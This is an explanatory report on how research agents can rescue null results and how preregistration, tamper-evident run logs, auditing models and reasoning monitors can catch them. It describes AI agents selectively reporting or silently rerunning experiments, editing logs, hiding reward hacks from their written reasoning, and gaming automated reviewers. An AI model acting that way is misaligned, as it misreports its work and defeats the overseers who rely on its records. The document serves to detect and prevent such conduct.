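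That guarantee holds only if each prediction is false whenever the main hypothesis is false. *Sound Agentic Science* describes how this can fail when an agent finds a significant genetic association in one type of blood cell, which it may take as evidence of a regulatory effect that doesn't exist. The error rate also covers only false positives, so it doesn't protect against missing real effects. Choosing the checks and the passing score before seeing the results partly addresses both problems.

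### A plan for the honesty experiment

Suppose the developer decides to settle whether the training method makes the small model more honest. The agent has already run the experiment once, using five seeds, and found a gain of 1.2 points. It now files this plan, and the harness releases the test questions only after the plan is filed.

| Item | What the agent commits to |
|---|---|
| Pilot work | It lists the first experiment and all five seeds with their scores, and counts none of them in the result |
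| Outcome | The share of honest answers, marked by a frozen scoring script |
| Other measures | Agreement with false claims and the share of refused questions, both reported whatever they show |
| Questions | A reviewer removes ambiguous ones before any model answers |
| Runs | Ten new seeds, numbered in advance, with 500 fresh questions for each trained model and 5,000 for the original |
| Stopping rule | One analysis after the tenth run, with no earlier look and no extra seeds |
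| Crashes | A run restarts, with the same seed, only if a hardware or software failure stopped it before scoring; a second failure goes into the report as a missing run |
| Faults in the code | The agent describes the fault without mentioning scores, fixes it for every model and reports the results before and after |
| Test | A comparison of averages that treats each training run as one observation, with a 95 percent confidence interval |

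The crash rule matters because a low score is easy to blame on a fault. If the agent dismissed the five lowest of ten runs as crashes, the average would rise by about 2 points. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, proposes that only failures of the harness or the model's provider should justify a rerun. It also recommends deciding beforehand whether the best, average or latest score will count. Under the honesty plan, a run still counts as completed if the method itself made training unstable, however badly the model scores.

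The plan includes measuring the share of questions the model refuses, as an attempt to refute the hypothesis, because a model that refuses more often might look more honest without being more truthful.

If scores vary between runs as much as they did in the pilot, the confidence interval will extend about 2.4 points on either side of the result. The experiment would detect a real gain of 5 points about 98 percent of the time and a gain of 3 points about 70 percent of the time. The developer, who has less incentive than the agent to make the test easy to pass, sets the rule for the verdict. The method counts as working if the whole interval lies above zero, and as harmful if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes zero but ends below 5 points, the agent reports that the method doesn't produce a gain of the size the developer wanted. If it includes both zero and 5, the result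 is inconclusive.

The agent also drafts the report of a null result in advance, leaving blanks for the numbers. If the average gain were again 1.2 points, the report would read: "Ten training runs raised the share of honest answers by 1.2 points on average (95 percent interval: −1.2 to 3.6). We found no clear effect, and a gain of 5 points is unlikely." It would then list all ten scores. This result would be more useful than the first null, which did not rule out gains of up to 7 points.

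The next table applies the plan to the six ways of rescuing a null result.

| Practice | What the plan prevents or exposes | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome switching | Anyone who compares the plan with the report can see a switch | Rely on nobody comparing them |
| Selective reporting | A missing seed leaves a gap in the numbering | File plans for four models and report one |
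| Optional stopping | The number of runs is fixed | Abandon the experiment if early scores look poor, unless the harness hides them |
| Dropping data | Exclusions come before any answers | Blame a fault in the code for bad answers |
| HARKing | A gain on medical questions has to appear as an unplanned finding | Make that finding the headline |
| Silent rerun | Extra seeds fall outside the plan | Repeat the whole plan and report the best result |

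Committing to a plan too early can make the research worse. Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they rushed into full experiments when a small trial would have shown that an idea was hopeless. The team did not confirm this at full scale, but it is a good reason to let the agent explore freely and to fix in advance only the experiment that will support the claim.

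Repeating the whole plan is the hardest of these loopholes to close, because every copy would look like a properly preregistered study. With twenty secret runs, a useless method would have a 40 percent chance of showing at least one significant gain. To prevent this, the harness has to issue the test questions only once per plan and record every filed plan in a list the agent can't edit.

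## What logs, monitors and reviewers can catch

A list of every filed plan would show that an agent had run the same plan twenty times, but only to someone who compared the list with the report. Reviewers usually see only the finished paper. To test how much this limits them, Luo and colleagues gave an auditing model either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

### Auditing with and without the record

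The auditor was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. For each of four faults, the researchers assembled 200 projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the fault and half without. The auditor's instructions named the fault and described how to recognise it. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time, but it still raised a false alarm on 30 percent of the projects without the fault.

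| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Selective reporting here meant testing several methods and reporting only the ones with the best test results. From the paper alone, the auditor flagged 32 percent of the projects that had done this and 25 percent of those that had not, so a flag was very weak evidence of selective reporting. Adding the logs and code doubled the detection rate but did not reduce false alarms. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but it could do much less with the paper alone, because a paper that omits failed runs can look the same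 as a paper from a project that had no failed runs.

The researchers planted faults by hand when the two systems had rarely or never committed them. For example, they rewrote a project's code so that the training data included the test data, then changed the logs to match. A real leak might leave less evidence, so the 83 percent detection rate for that fault may be too high. The auditor always received the logs and code together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

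Half of the projects in each set had the fault, which makes a flag look more reliable than it would be in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers report selectively. At the rates in the table, an auditor with the logs and code would flag 67 of them, along with 243 of the 900 sound papers, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Such flags are good enough for choosing which papers to read closely, but far too unreliable for rejecting a paper automatically.

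### What a run log should hold

A run log is more useful if the developer designs each entry for this kind of audit.

| Item in each entry | What it helps a reviewer find |
|---|---|
| Run number, start time and plan | Runs missing from the report |
| Code version | A fix that the agent applied to only one model |
| Data version, with any removed rows | Questions that the agent dropped after a bad score |
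| Seed and settings | Repeats of the same experiment |
| Every score on every measure | A switch to a more favourable outcome |
| How the run ended | Low scores that the agent blamed on a crash |
| Reason for discarding the run, with the time | Reasons that the agent wrote only after seeing the score |

The harness should create the log entry when the run starts, before the score is known, and store the log where the agent can't change it. An agent that keeps its own records can leave things out without meaning to, as Claude Fable 5 did when it checked its experiments against its launch script instead of its plan. An agent with write access could also falsify the logs, just as the researchers who planted leaks had to edit the logs to match.

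Developers commonly protect a log by putting a hash of the previous log entry into each new one, so that changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. An agent that could rewrite the whole file could recalculate every hash, so the developer also needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

Counting runs is difficult because an agent can write one script that trains ten models and launch it as a single run. The program that scores the models should therefore log every request it receives. The developer can also compare the log with the computing bill. If each training run takes half an hour and the project used six hours, the agent had time for about twelve runs, even if it reported fewer. Neither the log nor the bill would reveal an experiment on a computer outside the harness, or the tests an agent would have chosen if the data had looked different.

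### Eleven runs missing from a paper

Suppose the agent in the honesty experiment reports that training raised the share of honest answers from 60.0 to 65.4 percent (p = 0.02). It asked the original model 5,000 questions and the trained one 500. But the log contains twelve training runs under the same plan, each with a new seed and 500 new questions.

| Run | Honest answers | Reason in the log for leaving it out |
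|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 61.2%, 58.8%, 60.4% | "Pilot", entered after the third score |
| 4 | No score | The server failed during training |
| 5–8 | 62.0%, 57.4%, 59.6%, 63.0% | None |
| 9–11 | 58.2%, 61.6%, 60.2% | "Unstable training", entered after the scores |
| 12 | 65.4% | Reported in the paper |

The reviewer first traces the 65.4 percent to run 12 and confirms that the model, the measure and the arithmetic all match the paper. The reviewer finds the problem only by counting the other runs under the plan and checking whether there was a good reason to exclude each one.

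The agent had a good reason to exclude run 4, which never produced a score. The pilot label would be acceptable if the agent had applied it before the first run. To check the claim of unstable training, the reviewer can compare the training curves from runs 9 to 11 with the curve from run 12. If the curves look alike, the agent has no grounds for treating those runs differently. It has no excuse for excluding runs 5 to 8.

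Across the eleven completed runs, the trained model averaged 60.7 percent honest answers, a gain of 0.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 2.7, so the result is null. Even if the reviewer accepted every reason in the log for excluding a run, the remaining five would average only 61.5 percent, still well within the noise. The paper's p-value would have been right for a single planned run. But if the method were useless, the best of eleven completed runs would still do at least as well as the paper's result about one time in ten, from chance variation in the questions alone.

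### Tracing a number to its source

In that example, the reported number did come from the experiment the paper described. But most of the unsupported results in the sample Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled were real numbers in the wrong place. A reviewer can't find such errors by searching the agent's files for the number, because the number is there. Such searches accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers.

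Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It works without a language model:

1. It takes a number from the paper and collects the words around it, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores the agent's notes and code, since a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
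3. It scores how well the words attached to each matching value fit the words around the claim.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. If any of these decoys fits as well as the real number, the match could be a coincidence.

The score in the third step is

score = shared words / √(all distinct words in the two sets × words around the claim)

and the program certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten decoys. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a result file under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, so it certified the claim. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting and scored only 0.11. A human annotator agreed that the number had come from the wrong place.

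The program certified 85 of the 211 results in the labelled sample, and annotators had judged 78 of those 85 to be traceable. Annotators could also trace most of the results it did not certify. The program often missed these because the sentence was crowded or the file was vaguely named. An uncertified number is a reason for a person to check, but treating it as evidence of misconduct would be wrong more often than right.

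Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence, made the opposite trade-off. It recognised 95 percent of the traceable results but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work well together. Of the results that the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

Tracing every number can also expose problems that a judge misses by checking only a few. The judge in *Into the Unknown* rated the integrity of Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program could certify only 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63 percent of Sol's. The judge had only two or three questions about tracing numbers in each paper, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results carefully and the rest less so. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of Opus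 5.5's numbers to confirm it.

They expect that agents could avoid most of these errors by inserting numbers into a paper from the result files instead of retyping them. Similarly, Meta's A/B testing agent already has to link its tables to their sources. Clear names in the files would help too. But tracing numbers to their sources would not reveal the missing runs in the honesty experiment. The 65.4 percent would pass because run 12 did produce it, just as the leaked result in the 936-agent society would have passed that community's ledger.

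### Reading the agent's reasoning

A run log records what an agent did, and the agent's written reasoning may also explain why. Anthropic's monitor relied on such explanations to distinguish ordinary checks from reruns done in the hope of a lucky score. A monitor that reads reasoning can catch far more than one that sees only actions, but it depends on agents continuing to write down their motives.

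Training can make a model less likely to mention its reward hacks in its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.

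If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, so a developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving, but the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, though a single small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in other models. The model also wasn't part of any production system. Google had applied the penalty to the reasoning by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode to explain why the company doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

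The same could happen with null results. If a developer penalised agents for writing that they planned to rerun an experiment until it scored well, the agents might learn to rerun it without saying so. Ranking methods by their average score would remove the reward for reruns and leave agents free to discuss them.

Researchers have become less confident that written reasoning will stay informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what their reasoning showed. This was reassuring because it is hard for a model to hide a plan in reasoning it can't control. However, Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

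By November, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, according to its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor could catch a model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

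Rerunning an experiment takes little thought, so an agent could easily do it without writing down a reason. Questioning the agent partway through, as Arcadia did, depends on the agent answering truthfully. A complete run log avoids much of this difficulty. If an agent runs an experiment twelve times and the report has to include every run, the reviewer doesn't need to know why the agent started the last eleven.

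### More reports than people can read

*Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* points out that most peer reviewers have little incentive to look beyond the paper itself, and limited time even if they want to. Agents make the shortage of time much worse. Goldacre's team needed one to seven hours to compare each clinical trial with its plan. In Anthropic's larger alignment project, teams of agents produced 1,601 methods, with at most two days per team. At one hour per method, a person would need 40 working weeks to check them all.

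Reviewers can still learn a lot from a random sample of reports. If 5 percent of reports hide a rescued null result, a reviewer who thoroughly checks 59 random reports has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who notices only two thirds of the cases needs about 90 reports for the same chance. Finding none in a sample that size would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5 percent. The sample has to be random because agents or their users would choose the tidiest reports if the selection were left to them.

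An auditing model can direct people to the reports most likely to have problems. In the earlier example with 1,000 papers, it flagged 310, including 67 of the 100 that reported selectively. A person who read 310 random papers would find about 31, less than half as many. The model missed the other 33, so some random checks are still worthwhile.

Automated reviewers create their own risks. Luo and colleagues mention that human researchers have hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers, often successfully, and warn that research agents could do something similar. An agent with unlimited access to the auditor could also keep rewriting a paper until it passes, which would make the audit another score to optimize. Limiting the agent to one audit per paper, with the log attached, would prevent this.

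*Living the metascience dream* predicts that AI checks will at first lower acceptance rates by finding faults that people missed, and that researchers will then build the checks into their work. It also warns that journals may confuse passing the checks with good science. The honesty experiment could pass every check of its numbers and logs and still use questions that have little to do with honesty. Someone has to judge the questions, and reviewers will have more time for that if AI checks the arithmetic.

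Agents' jargon can make this judgement harder. Arcadia's researchers had to follow a couple of hundred submissions as the jargon grew more obscure. There is little evidence on how common this is, but it could easily hide a change of outcome. Suppose the agent starts calling resistance to false claims "candour" and later writes that training improved candour. A reader who missed the definition would think the honesty test had succeeded. Naming each measure in the plan and rejecting reports that use other names would make such a switch easier to spot.

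### Who answers for the paper

An agent can't answer for these faults. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) argues that agents don't qualify as authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. It also argues against calling them scientists. The people who use them have to supervise the work, disclose accurately what the agents did, and respond to questions from other scientists and the public.

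For the twelve runs in the honesty experiment, this means the person who signs the paper should know how many runs there were and be able to explain each exclusion. They couldn't adequately explain one by saying that the agent chose the run, or by blaming the harness if they had set it up to forward only the best result. Responsibility gives people a reason to check, but they also need time, and someone who signs a hundred agent-written papers a month probably can't meaningfully answer for them.

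Journals and conferences could hold authors to account more easily if they required the complete logs and code with every agent-written paper and actively audited them, as Luo and colleagues recommend. The audits matter as much as the requirement. Medicine already has public trial registries, but the five leading journals in Goldacre's study still published 58 trials that needed a correction, because no one was responsible for comparing papers with plans. Journals that collected logs without checking them would probably do no better.

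Some logs would also contain private data or trade secrets. A journal could let an auditor examine these logs in confidence and publish only the number of runs, the plan and the reasons for exclusions. Those details would be enough to expose the eleven missing runs.

If journals required logs only for agent-written papers, researchers could avoid the requirement by hiding the agent's role. Luo and colleagues note that conferences have already accepted several papers from automated systems, which gives unscrupulous researchers a reason to submit many more under their own names. A journal could avoid this problem by asking for a run log with every computational paper, whether a person or an agent did the work.
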